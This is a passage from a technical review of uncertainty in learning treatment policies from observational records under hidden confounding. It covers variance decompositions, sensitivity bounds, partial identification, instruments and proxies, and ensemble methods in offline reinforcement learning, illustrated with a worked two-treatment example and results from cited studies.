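With a limited number of records, it is hard even in principle to tell a shortage of data from a problem that more data cannot solve. In *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, Gustafson (2005) considers two imperfect tests for an exposure that cannot be observed directly. The two-by-two table of results can determine only three numbers, but the model has five unknowns. Sampling two subpopulations with different exposure rates solves this in theory, because the data can then determine six numbers and the model has six unknowns. But with 2,000 people, a true average rate of 30%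 and a ten-point difference between the subpopulations, the typical error in the estimated rate is still about 12 percentage points, roughly twice the error for a twenty-point difference. More records would eventually help here, but they would never help if the two rates were equal. An analyst with one data set of moderate size might not be able to tell which situation applies.

### The part of the noise that comes from the hidden factor

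Recording $z$ would show how much of the noise in World 2 comes from the hidden factor. If everyone got A, the variance of a patient's reward would be 0.24. It would be 0.2275 among patients with $z=1$ and 0.1275 among those with $z=0$, for an average of 0.1775. The remaining 0.0625, about a quarter of the total, comes from the difference in mean reward between the two groups, and it looks like noise only because the chart doesn't record $z$.

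That quarter matters for treatment because a policy with access to $z$ would give A to patients with $z=1$ and B to the rest, for an average reward of 0.575. The doctors average 0.55, and a policy limited to the chart averages at most 0.5. Removing confounding from the estimate of A's value would lead to the right choice among chart-based policies, but it would not recover the information about $z$ that the chart lacks.

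So the size of the noise term depends on what was recorded. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a die. All the uncertainty about a throw is noise if nothing more is measured, but exact measurements of the die's position and motion would remove it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept this for dice but point out that in standard quantum mechanics some randomness is part of physical law, and no extra measurement removes it. Recovery from sepsis is presumably closer to the die, although no hospital could measure everything that affects it.

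The theorem also doesn't cleanly separate noise from shortage of data. If $\sigma$ is itself uncertain, the average of $\sigma^2$ equals the square of the average of $\sigma$ plus the variance of $\sigma$, a split that Pace and colleagues write out for normal distributions. This variance reflects uncertainty about how large the noise is, which more records reduce, but it is part of the theorem's noise term.

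### A separate kind of uncertainty, or part of epistemic uncertainty

Pace and colleagues treat uncertainty caused by confounding as separate from aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They call confounding bias a structural error and say that measures of the other two kinds cannot capture it, because the bias does not depend on the amount of data. Others would call this uncertainty epistemic, and much of the disagreement comes from two definitions of "epistemic".

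The broad definition counts all uncertainty other than noise as epistemic. Gruber and colleagues use this definition, with noise defined as the variance of the outcome given the recorded features. Confounding is then epistemic, since an experiment could resolve it. The narrow definition, used so far, covers only uncertainty that more records of the same kind would remove. Gruber and colleagues trace this usage to the rise of deep learning, when researchers began to assume that networks were flexible enough to represent the truth and that they only had to find the right parameters.

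Shaker and Hüllermeier use both ideas in the same paper. They describe epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that additional information can reduce, a definition broad enough to include information from an experiment. They also note that a consistent learner will identify the best hypothesis available to it as the number of records grows without limit. In the two-action example, that hypothesis is A's observed mean, not its interventional value.

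Several recent papers take the broad view of epistemic uncertainty but still distinguish its sources. Rahman and colleagues call both the removable and the lasting parts of their ranges epistemic. They separate the two because collecting more records can reduce the first, while the second calls for measuring new variables or running a randomised trial. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) also calls the uncertainty that remains with unlimited data epistemic, and adds that only a more restrictive prior could remove it without new kinds of data. Haußmann and colleagues do not discuss hidden confounding, but their scheme includes epistemic uncertainty that persists with infinite data until someone corrects the underlying assumptions.

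McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, likewise describes "structural identification uncertainty" as a form of epistemic uncertainty, but denies that ensembles and calibration can deal with it. In one demonstration with simulated pea plants, Mendel's rules of inheritance and two independent weighted coin flips fit the pooled offspring of a cross equally well. Recording which cross produced each plant, and adding other kinds of cross, separates the two explanations. Among networks that predicted about equally well, disagreement about the offspring of a different cross fell from 0.095 to 0.029 once they had this information.

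Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a paper with prose generated by a language model, argues for a third category alongside noise and epistemic uncertainty. This "ontological" uncertainty is doubt about whether a model includes the right variables. It is broader than confounding, and Fauriat holds that no formal method can measure it from inside the model. That limit applies only partly to confounding. An analyst who has listed World 1 and World 2 can easily calculate the disagreement between them, but a world that nobody thought of contributes nothing to any of the three terms.

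The theorem is not enough to settle the dispute, because its last two terms can always be merged. Their sum is the variance of $\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w]$ over worlds and parameters jointly. If we treat the world as one more unknown parameter, the formula becomes the usual split into noise and epistemic uncertainty. The merged term is $0.0024+0.01=0.0124$ with 100 recorded uses of A, and still slightly above 0.01 with 10,000.

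Keeping the two figures separate matters more than the name. Gruber and colleagues describe active learning, in which software decides which cases to label next, and report that choosing cases with high epistemic uncertainty works better than choosing at random. If the two figures were merged, such software could keep requesting records of a confounded treatment that add no information about its value. McCormick warns that a single epistemic score can similarly mislead people into thinking that only more data or better parameter estimates are needed.

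### What reduces each term

Recording $z$ can temporarily worsen the shortage of data. Suppose the records contain 100 uses of A in World 2, about 90 of them for patients with $z=1$. Estimating A's value then requires a separate average for patients with $z=0$, who make up half the population but only about ten of these records. The variance due to shortage of data rises from 0.0024 to about 0.0038. This increase is usually worth accepting, because the confounding term of 0.01 disappears if $z$ was the only hidden confounder.

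Randomising the treatment can reduce the confounding term even if nobody knows what $z$ is. In the 100-patient experiment described earlier, 60 recoveries would be $1.5^{20}$ (about 3,300) times as likely in World 1 as in World 2. The weight on World 1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.9997, and the confounding term would fall from 0.01 to about 0.00001. The noise would remain, including any part of it due to $z$.

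| Step | Noise | Shortage of data | Confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding records of the same kind | Stays about the same | Shrinks towards zero | Stays the same |
| Recording $z$ | Falls if $z$ helps to predict the outcome | Can rise at first, as the records divide into smaller groups | Disappears if $z$ was the only hidden confounder and both actions occur at each of its values |
| Randomising actions | Stays about the same | Shrinks as results accumulate | Shrinks towards zero for the actions and kinds of patient in the trial |

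## What bounds on hidden confounding show

The size of the confounding term depends on the weights given to the worlds compatible with the records, and these weights can't be determined from the records. Researchers can avoid choosing weights by reporting the full range of an action's values across those worlds, an approach called partial identification. The range is often too wide to base a decision on. To narrow it, researchers have to assume a limit on the confounding or find another kind of data.

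### The range without any assumption

In the two-action example, half the patients got A, and 60% of them recovered. Nobody knows how the other half would have done under A. If none of them would have recovered, A's interventional value is $0.5\times0.6=0.30$. If all would have, it is $0.30+0.50=0.80$. A's value therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.80, and by the same reasoning B's lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind, which require only that outcomes have a lowest and a highest possible value.

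If doctors chose an action for a share $p$ of patients, the range for that action is $1-p$ wide, however many records there are. The ranges for two actions always overlap or touch, because the patients who got one action are exactly those whose results under the other are unknown. So without an assumption, records can never show that one of two actions is strictly better. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, call policy learning from such ranges highly conservative.

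### A limit on how strongly doctors reacted

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of an action. The odds are the chance of choosing the action divided by the chance of not choosing it. The model assumes that for every value of $z$,

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\ \le\ \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,z)\,/\,[1-\pi_b(a\mid s,z)]}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,[1-\pi_b(a\mid s)]}\ \le\ \Lambda$$

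The numerator is the odds for a doctor who knows $z$, and the denominator is the odds among all patients with the same chart, which can be estimated from the records. At $\Lambda=1$ there is no confounding. In the example the overall odds of A are 1, so at $\Lambda=2$ the doctors may give A to any group of patients with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. World 2, where they use 0.9 and 0.1, requires a $\Lambda$ of at least 9. Its confounding strength $\Gamma$ is also 9, but the two measures agree only because the example is symmetrical. $\Gamma$ compares two values of the hidden factor within one world, whereas $\Lambda$ is an assumed limit on how far the odds depart from the average.

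By Bayes' rule, this limit on the doctors also limits how much the patients who got B can differ from those who got A. Let $m$ be the share of B's patients who would have recovered with A. Among A's patients, 60% recovered and 40% did not, and neither share can change by more than a factor of $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{0.6}{\Lambda}\le m\le 0.6\,\Lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.4}{\Lambda}\le 1-m\le 0.4\,\Lambda$$

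At $\Lambda=2$, the first condition keeps $m$ above 0.3 and the second keeps it below 0.8. A's value is $0.5\times0.6+0.5\,m$, so it lies between 0.45 and 0.70. The same steps for B give a range from 0.375 to 0.625.

| $\Lambda$ | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.40 to 0.73 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
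| 9 | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| No limit | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The ranges first touch at $\Lambda=1.25$, which is very little confounding. Suppose that of 2,000 patients, 1,100 would recover with either treatment and 900 with neither. Doctors give A to 600 of the first group (55%) and 400 of the second (44%). The records then show 600 recoveries among the 1,000 patients who got A and 500 among the 1,000 who got B, as before, even though the choice of treatment makes no difference to any patient.

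Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, prove a general formula for the narrowest range that the data and a given $\Lambda$ allow. The formula gives the same figures for this example. They also show that an earlier, popular method can produce ranges that are far too wide, because it lets the doctors' choices vary with the chart in ways that are inconsistent with the records. In one of their examples, half of all patients get the treatment whatever their chart shows, yet the earlier method allows for doctors who treat a third of the patients with low readings and two thirds of those with high ones. The better the chart predicts the outcome, the larger this excess width can be. When a recorded feature has a standard deviation three times that of the remaining noise, the earlier range is at least three times too wide. A wide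 range can therefore come from a loose calculation as well as from confounding.

The ranges also limit the confounding term from the variance theorem, whatever weights the worlds are given. At $\Lambda=2$, A's range has width 0.25, and a quantity confined to an interval of that width has a variance of at most $0.125^2$, or about 0.016. A's confounding term could therefore be anything from zero to about 0.016, depending on the weights.

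### Adding a shortage of data to the range

The figures above treat the observed means as exact. For a real patient, a researcher has to estimate the likely outcomes and the doctors' usual choices from limited records. Jesson and colleagues built an estimator that accounts for both this uncertainty and confounding. One neural network predicts the distribution of outcomes under each treatment as a mixture of bell curves, and a second predicts the chance of treatment. For a given $\Lambda$, the software draws outcomes from the first network and sorts them. It then searches for the cut-off that produces the lowest average when outcomes below it get extra weight, and the cut-off that produces the highest average when outcomes above it do. Combining the results for the two treatments gives a lower limit $\underline{\tau}$ and an upper limit $\overline{\tau}$ for the treatment effect.

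An ensemble of networks, each with its own parameters $\theta$, supplies many such pairs of limits. The final range extends two standard deviations beyond their averages:

$$\Big[\ \mathbb{E}_\theta[\underline{\tau}_\theta]-2\,\mathrm{SD}_\theta[\underline{\tau}_\theta]\,,\ \ \mathbb{E}_\theta[\overline{\tau}_\theta]+2\,\mathrm{SD}_\theta[\overline{\tau}_\theta]\ \Big]$$

The software makes no recommendation if this range contains zero. Jesson and colleagues decide which patients to refer to a doctor first by raising $\Lambda$ for each patient until the range reaches zero. They first refer the patients whose range reaches zero at the lowest $\Lambda$, because it would take the least confounding to overturn those patients' recommendations.

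Their first test used simulated patients with one recorded feature, so the true strength of confounding was known. The table shows the learned policy's error over 50 data sets of 1,000 training records each. The error is the mean squared gap between the learned policy's average cost and that of the best policy, multiplied by 100.

| True limit on confounding | Assumed $\Lambda=1.6$ | Assumed $\Lambda=2.7$ | Assumed $\Lambda=4.5$ |
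|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 2.7 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4.5 | 3.99 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The policy did best when the assumed limit on confounding was right. Assuming too little confounding led to errors as large as 3.99, while assuming too much led to errors of at most 0.38. An earlier method, which averages similar records instead of using neural networks, had errors of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.52 when given the correct limits. In a second test, images of handwritten digits replaced the single feature. With the correct limit, average costs were between −1.40 and −1.38, close to the best possible −1.41.

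The third test used IHDP, a standard data set about an infant health programme, and hid one recorded feature from the networks. As the software referred more cases, it made fewer errors on the rest. Referring cases by the combined range worked better than referring them by the ensemble's disagreement or the confounding range alone, which suggests that the two carry different information. But users still had to specify how much confounding to allow for, and the outcomes were simulated.

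The estimator's range is also slightly wider than necessary, because its formula leaves out the requirement that the doctors' choices add up to the recorded share of patients on A. In the two-action example at $\Lambda=2$, the formula places A between 0.43 and 0.75, while the narrowest range is 0.45 to 0.70. The lower end of the formula's range implies that 48% of patients got A, and the upper end implies 42%, when the true figure is 50%.

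### Telling which part more records could remove

A combined range doesn't show whether it is worth collecting more data. Rahman and colleagues address this with the split into removable and lasting parts mentioned earlier. They start from a confidence set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains every distribution of records that the sample leaves plausible. It includes the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For each distribution $P$ in the set, $\mathcal{I}_P$ is the range of effects across all causal models that reproduce $P$ and agree with a given causal diagram. They then define

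$$\text{lasting part}=L=\bigcap_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\mathcal{I}_P\,,\qquad \text{removable part}=\{\,q \notin L : q\in\mathcal{I}_P \text{ for some } P \text{ in } \mathcal{C}\,\}$$

In the two-action example with 100 recorded uses of A, the true observed mean could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. With no limit on confounding, A's value could range from 0.25 to 0.75 if that mean is 0.5, and from 0.35 to 0.85 if it is 0.7. The lasting part is the overlap of all the possible ranges, 0.35 to 0.75. The removable part is the two strips on either side, 0.25 to 0.35 and 0.75 to 0.85. With 10,000 uses of A, the lasting part grows to about 0.305 to 0.795, and each strip narrows to 0.01.

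By the first proposition, if $\mathcal{C}$ includes the true distribution, the lasting part lies within the range that unlimited records would give. The lasting part is an intersection of ranges, so it lies inside each of them, including the one for the true distribution. If it contains both positive and negative effects, then unlimited records would not settle which action is better. The second proposition is weaker. It shows that more records can reduce the removable part but need not resolve the decision.

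These results lead to a simple procedure. If the whole range is on one side of zero, the better action can be chosen. If the lasting part contains zero, more variables are needed. Otherwise, more records are needed. In a simulation with a hidden confounder and 1,000 records, existing methods gave a range of −0.35 to 0.64 for the effect, but no way to tell how to narrow it. The lasting part was −0.26 to 0.56, so new variables were needed. Adding an instrument changed the lasting part to 0.02 to 0.44, which excludes zero. With a second instrument and 10,000 records, the whole range was above zero at 90% confidence.

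In a simulation without a hidden confounder, there was no lasting part, and the range narrowed from between −0.14 and 0.20 with 1,000 records to between −0.09 and 0.11 with 3,000. Both ranges contained the true effect, 0.06. These tests are direct evidence that software can distinguish the two causes, at least with discrete variables and a correct causal diagram. However, the computation is approximate because the software checks only about 100 distributions from the confidence set, and leaving some out can make the lasting part look larger than it is. The number of candidates can also grow exponentially with the number of variables.

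### Choosing a policy by its worst case

When the ranges overlap, the choice depends on what the decision-maker wants to avoid. In *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules*, Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues (2025) describe a pessimist, who picks the action with the highest lower limit, and an optimist, who picks the one with the highest upper limit. They prefer to minimise the largest possible loss from choosing wrongly. A fourth rule keeps the current treatment unless another is certain to be better. The table applies all four to the two-action example, with B as the current treatment in the last row.

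| Rule | All worlds up to $\Lambda=2$ | Only Worlds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lower limit | A (0.45 against 0.375) | B (0.5 against 0.4) |
| Highest upper limit | A (0.70 against 0.625) | A (0.6 against 0.5) |
| Smallest possible loss | A (0.175 against 0.325) | Tie (0.1 each) |
| Leave B only for a certain gain | B | B |

The pessimist chooses A in one column and B in the other. In the right-hand column, B is worth 0.5 in both worlds, so only A's value is uncertain. A limit on $\Lambda$ instead makes both values uncertain by the same amount. A pessimistic policy can therefore depend on which worlds its designer thought to include.

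Kallus and Zhou built a policy-learning method on the fourth rule. One of their motivations was hormone replacement therapy, which seemed to prevent heart disease in observational data until a randomised trial found the opposite. As *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) summarises it, the method chooses the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{w\in U_\Lambda}\ \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i(\pi,\pi_0)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

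Here $\lambda_i$ is patient $i$'s contribution to the estimated loss from replacing the current policy $\pi_0$ with $\pi$, and $U_\Lambda$ is the set of patient weights that $\Lambda$ allows. The inner step finds the weights that make the new policy look worst, which takes only a one-dimensional search. Kallus and Zhou prove that the learned policy does no worse than the current one, apart from an error that shrinks as records accumulate. The guarantee holds only if the true confounding is within the assumed limit.

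In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace the weights in this method with the narrowest ranges and compare two criteria. The first maximises the worst-case average outcome, as the pessimist does. The second maximises the worst-case improvement over treating nobody. In a simulation with a true limit of about 4.5, a method that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. The improvement criterion gave the better average outcome when the assumed $\Lambda$ was below 4.5, and the average-outcome criterion did better when it was above. Kallus and Zhou's method reduced the share of people treated much more sharply as $\Lambda$ rose, because its bounds are looser.

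Jin and colleagues' results on records of 9,223 applicants to a US job-training programme show how cautious such policies can become. Eligibility was random, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment, so people partly selected themselves into training. With no allowance for confounding, the learned policy assigned training to nearly everyone. Under the improvement criterion, it assigned training to almost nobody once $\Lambda$ reached 1.5. Under the average-outcome criterion at $\Lambda=2$, it assigned training to people with at least 10.5 years of schooling and earlier earnings below $35,144, but from $\Lambda=2.5$ upwards it did so for only about 5%. Jin and colleagues calibrated $\Lambda$ at 2.5 for the improvement criterion and 4.5 for the average-outcome criterion, and at those values neither policy is much use for deciding whom to train.

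### Narrowing the range with other data

An instrument must affect the outcome only through the treatment and be unrelated to the hidden factor. Suppose that on some days the ward has a senior doctor who prefers A, so 80% of patients get it, and on other days only 20% do. Patients arrive on either kind of day by chance, so A's value for the average patient is the same on both. If 60% recover after A on both kinds of day, the no-assumption range for A is 0.48 to 0.68 on the first kind and 0.12 to 0.92 on the second. A's value must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.48 and 0.68. This rules out World 2, where A is worth 0.40. If 50% recover after B on both kinds of day, B's value is between 0.40 and 0.60, so either treatment could still be better.

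Real instruments are often weaker. In the family records described earlier, Rahman and colleagues used the sex of the first two children as an instrument, since parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. With 1,000 records, the lasting part for the share of mothers who would work narrowed from 0.20–0.87 to 0.32–0.77, which was still too wide for a conclusion. Hruza and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's worst-case loss and its true loss is at most the combined width of the actions' ranges, averaged over patients. Narrower ranges therefore make a worst-case rule less cautious.

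A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden factor imperfectly. In World 2, suppose nurses note which patients they think have $z=1$ and are right 80% of the time, regardless of treatment or outcome. They mark 74% of the patients who got A but only 50% of all patients, so the treated group is clearly unusual. Adjusting for the notes as if they were $z$ would lower the estimate of A's value only from 0.60 to 0.57. If researchers know the error rate, they can calculate the true shares and recover the correct value, 0.40. If they know only that the nurses are right between 80% and 90% of the time, A's value lies between 0.40 and 0.54, assuming that $z$ has two values and that both kinds of error are equally common.

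Data from another hospital can help in a similar way. Suppose that hospital recorded $z$ and found that A cures 65% of patients with $z=1$ and 15% of the others. If patients respond the same way in both places, the local cure rate of 60% under A implies that 90% of the patients who got A had $z=1$. The share among those who got B is unknown, so between 45% and 95% of all local patients have $z=1$, and A's value is between 0.375 and 0.625. A local survey of how common $z$ is would then determine A's value. Liao and colleagues, whose method combines such sources with instruments and proxies, also have to assume which mechanisms are the same across sources. A wrong assumption would bias the result, as a hidden confounder does.

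### Where the limit comes from

Like the world weights, $\Lambda$ has to come from outside the records, and Jin and colleagues concede that how to choose it is unresolved.

One response is to report the smallest $\Lambda$ that would change the decision. In the two-action example this is 1.25, which corresponds to giving A to 55% of one group and 44% of another. A clinician can judge whether doctors might have reacted that strongly to something unrecorded, and may find this easier than assessing a probability for World 2.

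Recorded variables can also help in judging how large a limit on hidden confounding should be. Jin and colleagues studied 3,826 children who attended Head Start (a US preschool programme for poor families), another preschool or none. They removed each recorded variable in turn and took the 95th percentile of the changes in individual children's odds of attendance. Family income had the largest effect, a factor of 3.6, followed by the mother's score on an aptitude test at 2.6. The child's sex had the smallest, at 1.5. By that standard a limit of 1.25 is low, and the preference for A in the example would not be reliable.

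The method assumes that the hidden factor matters no more than the strongest recorded one. This is hard to defend in intensive care, where the missing factor may be a doctor's overall impression of the patient. In the Head Start example, the learned policy sent no children to Head Start when the analysis made no allowance for confounding. With the limit set at $\Lambda=3.6$, it sent a disadvantaged group there and most other children to no preschool. This recommendation was the same for every value of $\Lambda$ tried between 1.5 and 4, so the exact limit mattered less than whether the analysis allowed for confounding at all.

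An instrument, if available, can provide a second way to choose $\Lambda$. For the job-training data, Jin and colleagues raised $\Lambda$ until, for 80% of applicants, the resulting lower limits on the effect were no higher than those obtained using random eligibility as the instrument. This bases $\Lambda$ on evidence, but it requires an instrument that could already bound the effect without $\Lambda$.

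### Long sequences of decisions

The ranges widen quickly when each patient needs many decisions. Suppose a policy gives A at ten steps in a row, while doctors chose A half the time at each step, independently of earlier choices. Only one patient in 1,024 received the planned treatment throughout. With no assumption, the range for the policy's value covers 99.9% of all possible values. A limit of $\Lambda=2$ at each step helps less than it does for one decision, because the largest and smallest possible weights on a single record can differ by a factor of 2 for one step and $2^{10}$, or 1,024, for ten. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) warns that the bias from confounding can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

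Several methods avoid this growth by restricting the problem. Bruns-Smith (2022) writes in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that the bounds in that 2020 paper are informative only if confounding affects a single step. Those bounds might suit a study where one early decision, such as whether to start a drug, depends on bedside judgment and later doses follow a protocol. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes bounds for decisions that continue indefinitely and demonstrates them on a simulated grid.

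Bruns-Smith derives bounds for a fixed number of steps with confounding at each, provided that a new hidden factor is drawn at random at every step. A passing distraction on the ward might fit this assumption, but a patient's grey skin lasts for hours and can influence every decision made in that time. Pace and colleagues' model allows for such lasting influence because it keeps $z$ constant for the whole stay.

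## Neural-network estimates of noise and shortage of data, and tests of whether they separate

All of these ranges start from estimates of how recorded patients fared. When charts contain dozens of features, researchers usually get the estimates from neural networks, but a network that outputs a single number doesn't indicate how far off it may be. Researchers measure noise by having the network also output a variance, and they measure a shortage of data by comparing the predictions of several networks. Tests show that the two measures often overlap, and neither measures confounding.

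### Estimating noise with a variance or a full distribution

Suppose a network predicts how many days a patient will spend in intensive care. For each chart $x$ it outputs a mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2_\theta(x)$, which together describe a bell curve. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded outcomes $y_i$ as likely as possible under those curves. Apart from a constant, that means minimising

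$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\sigma^2_\theta(x_i)+\frac{(y_i-\mu_\theta(x_i))^2}{\sigma^2_\theta(x_i)}\right]$$

The first part penalises a large variance, and the second part penalises a variance that is too small for the error. If the prediction for one patient is two days off, the loss for that record is 2.0 at a variance of 1, 1.19 at a variance of 4 and 1.51 at a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. Because the network gives similar charts similar variances, the predicted variance settles near the average squared error for patients of that kind.

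The result is a good estimate of noise only if the means are about right. A network that fits a few records too closely underestimates the noise. In the simplest case, $n$ patients have identical charts and the network matches their average exactly. The fitted variance is then, on average, $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, or half when $n=2$. A network that fits too loosely overestimates the noise, because the errors in its means add to the fitted variance.

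A network that predicts a yes-or-no outcome needs no separate variance output, since a predicted probability $p$ implies a variance of $p(1-p)$. A bell curve describes some other outcomes poorly. If survival and death are equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and −1, the mean reward is 0 and the variance is 1, but no patient gets a reward near 0. Distributional reinforcement learning therefore trains networks to output a whole distribution of returns (total discounted rewards), for example as probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns or as a set of quantiles.

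### Estimating a shortage of data from disagreement

A deep ensemble varies only the networks' random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each network also gets its own random selection of the records. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) applied this to action values, using flags to mark which records each part of the network could train on.

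Varying a model's random starting point measures a different uncertainty from resampling its records. In the two-action example, a model with one adjustable number per action would reach 0.6 for A from any starting point, so an ensemble that varied only the starting points would show no disagreement, even with ten records. Resampling 100 uses of A would give the correct variance of about 0.0024. Large networks, however, reach different solutions from different starting points. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that deep ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, which appears to be the larger part in the tasks it studied. This is separate from how much the predictions would change with a different sample of patients.

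Dropout is a method that requires less computation. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step, which discourages overfitting. All units are normally on when the network makes predictions, but to estimate uncertainty, researchers leave dropout on, run the same chart through the network many times and treat each pass as the prediction of a different network. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses this procedure for signals from optical pulse sensors, recording a mean and a variance on every pass.

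The last-layer Laplace approximation also needs only one trained network. It keeps all layers but the last fixed and measures how sharply the loss rises as the last layer's weights move away from their best values. A sharp rise means that the records determine the weights precisely. The method approximates the uncertainty about the weights by a bell curve whose variance is the inverse of this curvature, then draws sets of weights from the curve and compares their predictions. In the two-action example, A has 60 recoveries in 100 uses, so the curvature of the loss at $p=0.6$ is

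$$\frac{60}{0.6^2}+\frac{40}{0.4^2}\approx 417$$

Its inverse is 0.0024, the same variance as before.

All these methods produce $M$ means $\mu_m$ and $M$ variances $\sigma_m^2$ for the same chart. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means, the estimates are

$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2\,,\qquad \text{shortage of data}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

This is the law of total variance again, with the choice of network replacing the parameters. The table shows made-up outputs from three networks that predict days in intensive care for two patients.

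| | Patient with a rare condition | Patient with a common condition |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 6, 7, 11 | 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 |
| Predicted variances | 9, 10, 11 | 14, 14.5, 15.5 |
| Noise | 10 | 14.67 |
| Shortage of data | 4.67 | 0.007 |
| Total | 14.67 | 14.67 |

For the rare condition, the three networks' means average 8, and their squared differences from 8 are 4, 1 and 9, which average 4.67. The total uncertainty is the same for both patients, but more records would help only with the first. The 4.67 figure is rough because it comes from only three networks. Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$, the usual correction for a small sample, would raise it to 7.

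For categories such as "recovers" and "dies", researchers often replace variance with entropy, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome at even odds and 0 for a certain one. In the formulas that Shaker and Hüllermeier use, total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, noise is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and shortage of data is the difference. If three networks all give a 50% chance of recovery, the noise is 1 bit and the shortage is 0. If they give 10%, 50% and 90%, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.65 of it is noise and 0.35 is shortage. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that, for a fixed total, raising one term lowers the other. When the noise is at its maximum, the measured shortage is therefore 0, even if the networks have seen almost no similar cases.

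### What changes with action values

A patient's length of stay is in the records, but the value of an action under a new policy is not. The network instead trains towards a target that it partly computes itself:

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')\,,\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state in the record, $a'$ is the action that the new policy would take there, and $\bar\theta$ is a slightly older copy of the network's parameters. Because the target contains an estimate, an error at one step affects the estimates for earlier steps. If the value at one step is 0.2 too high and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate ten steps earlier on the same path rises by 0.18. Errors at a state with few records matter only if the policy can lead there. Because the policy also chooses $a'$, the same record can get a new target when the policy changes during training.

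An ensemble must also carry uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones. Suppose three networks estimate the value of the next state at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the immediate reward is zero and the discount factor is 0.99. If each network uses its own estimate, their targets are 0.198, 0.495 and 0.792, so the difference carries over to the earlier state. If all three use the average, each gets the target 0.495 and the difference disappears, even though their estimates for the next state still differ. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) compares these designs in a small test problem. With independent targets, uncertainty was wider for states from which the policy led to regions with little data, as it should be. On harder benchmarks, two pessimistic versions with shared targets failed to learn successful policies, although they differed from the independent version in only two lines of code.

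Summing uncertainty over later steps can also mix in noise. *Some Supervision Required* (2022) trains a network to predict a discounted sum of single-step uncertainties. It measures each uncertainty by the squared gap between the current estimate and a target from a single recorded transition, and notes that this inflates the result. A chance change in the next state widens the gap just as a mistaken estimate would.

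Offline methods often use disagreement between networks to make their value estimates pessimistic. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble as a penalty on its estimates and tries to reduce the computation required. SAC-N uses the lowest value that any network gives each action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this ignores how the errors for different actions are correlated. Suppose one network values A at 0.8 and B at 0.4, another values them at 0.4 and 0.8, and the policy picks each action half the time. The lowest value for each action is 0.4, so SAC-N's estimate for the policy is 0.4, although both networks' values give 0.6. Chenreddy and Delage instead draw an ellipsoid around 90% of the networks' predictions and use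 the point inside it that is worst for the policy as a whole.

They tested this on data sets of different sizes, collected by behaviour policies that ranged from cautious to risk-seeking. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an optimal or near-optimal reference policy.

| Task and number of records | SAC-N | Ellipsoid | Behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 per state | 47 | 60 | 5 |
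| CartPole, 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 90 |
| CartPole, 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 89 |

The advantage is largest when records are scarce, which suggests that the ellipsoid makes better use of the disagreement. But these are policy scores, which do not show whether the disagreement is the right size. All the networks here also share one target, and Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge that without safeguards such as early stopping, the predictions could collapse to a single point.

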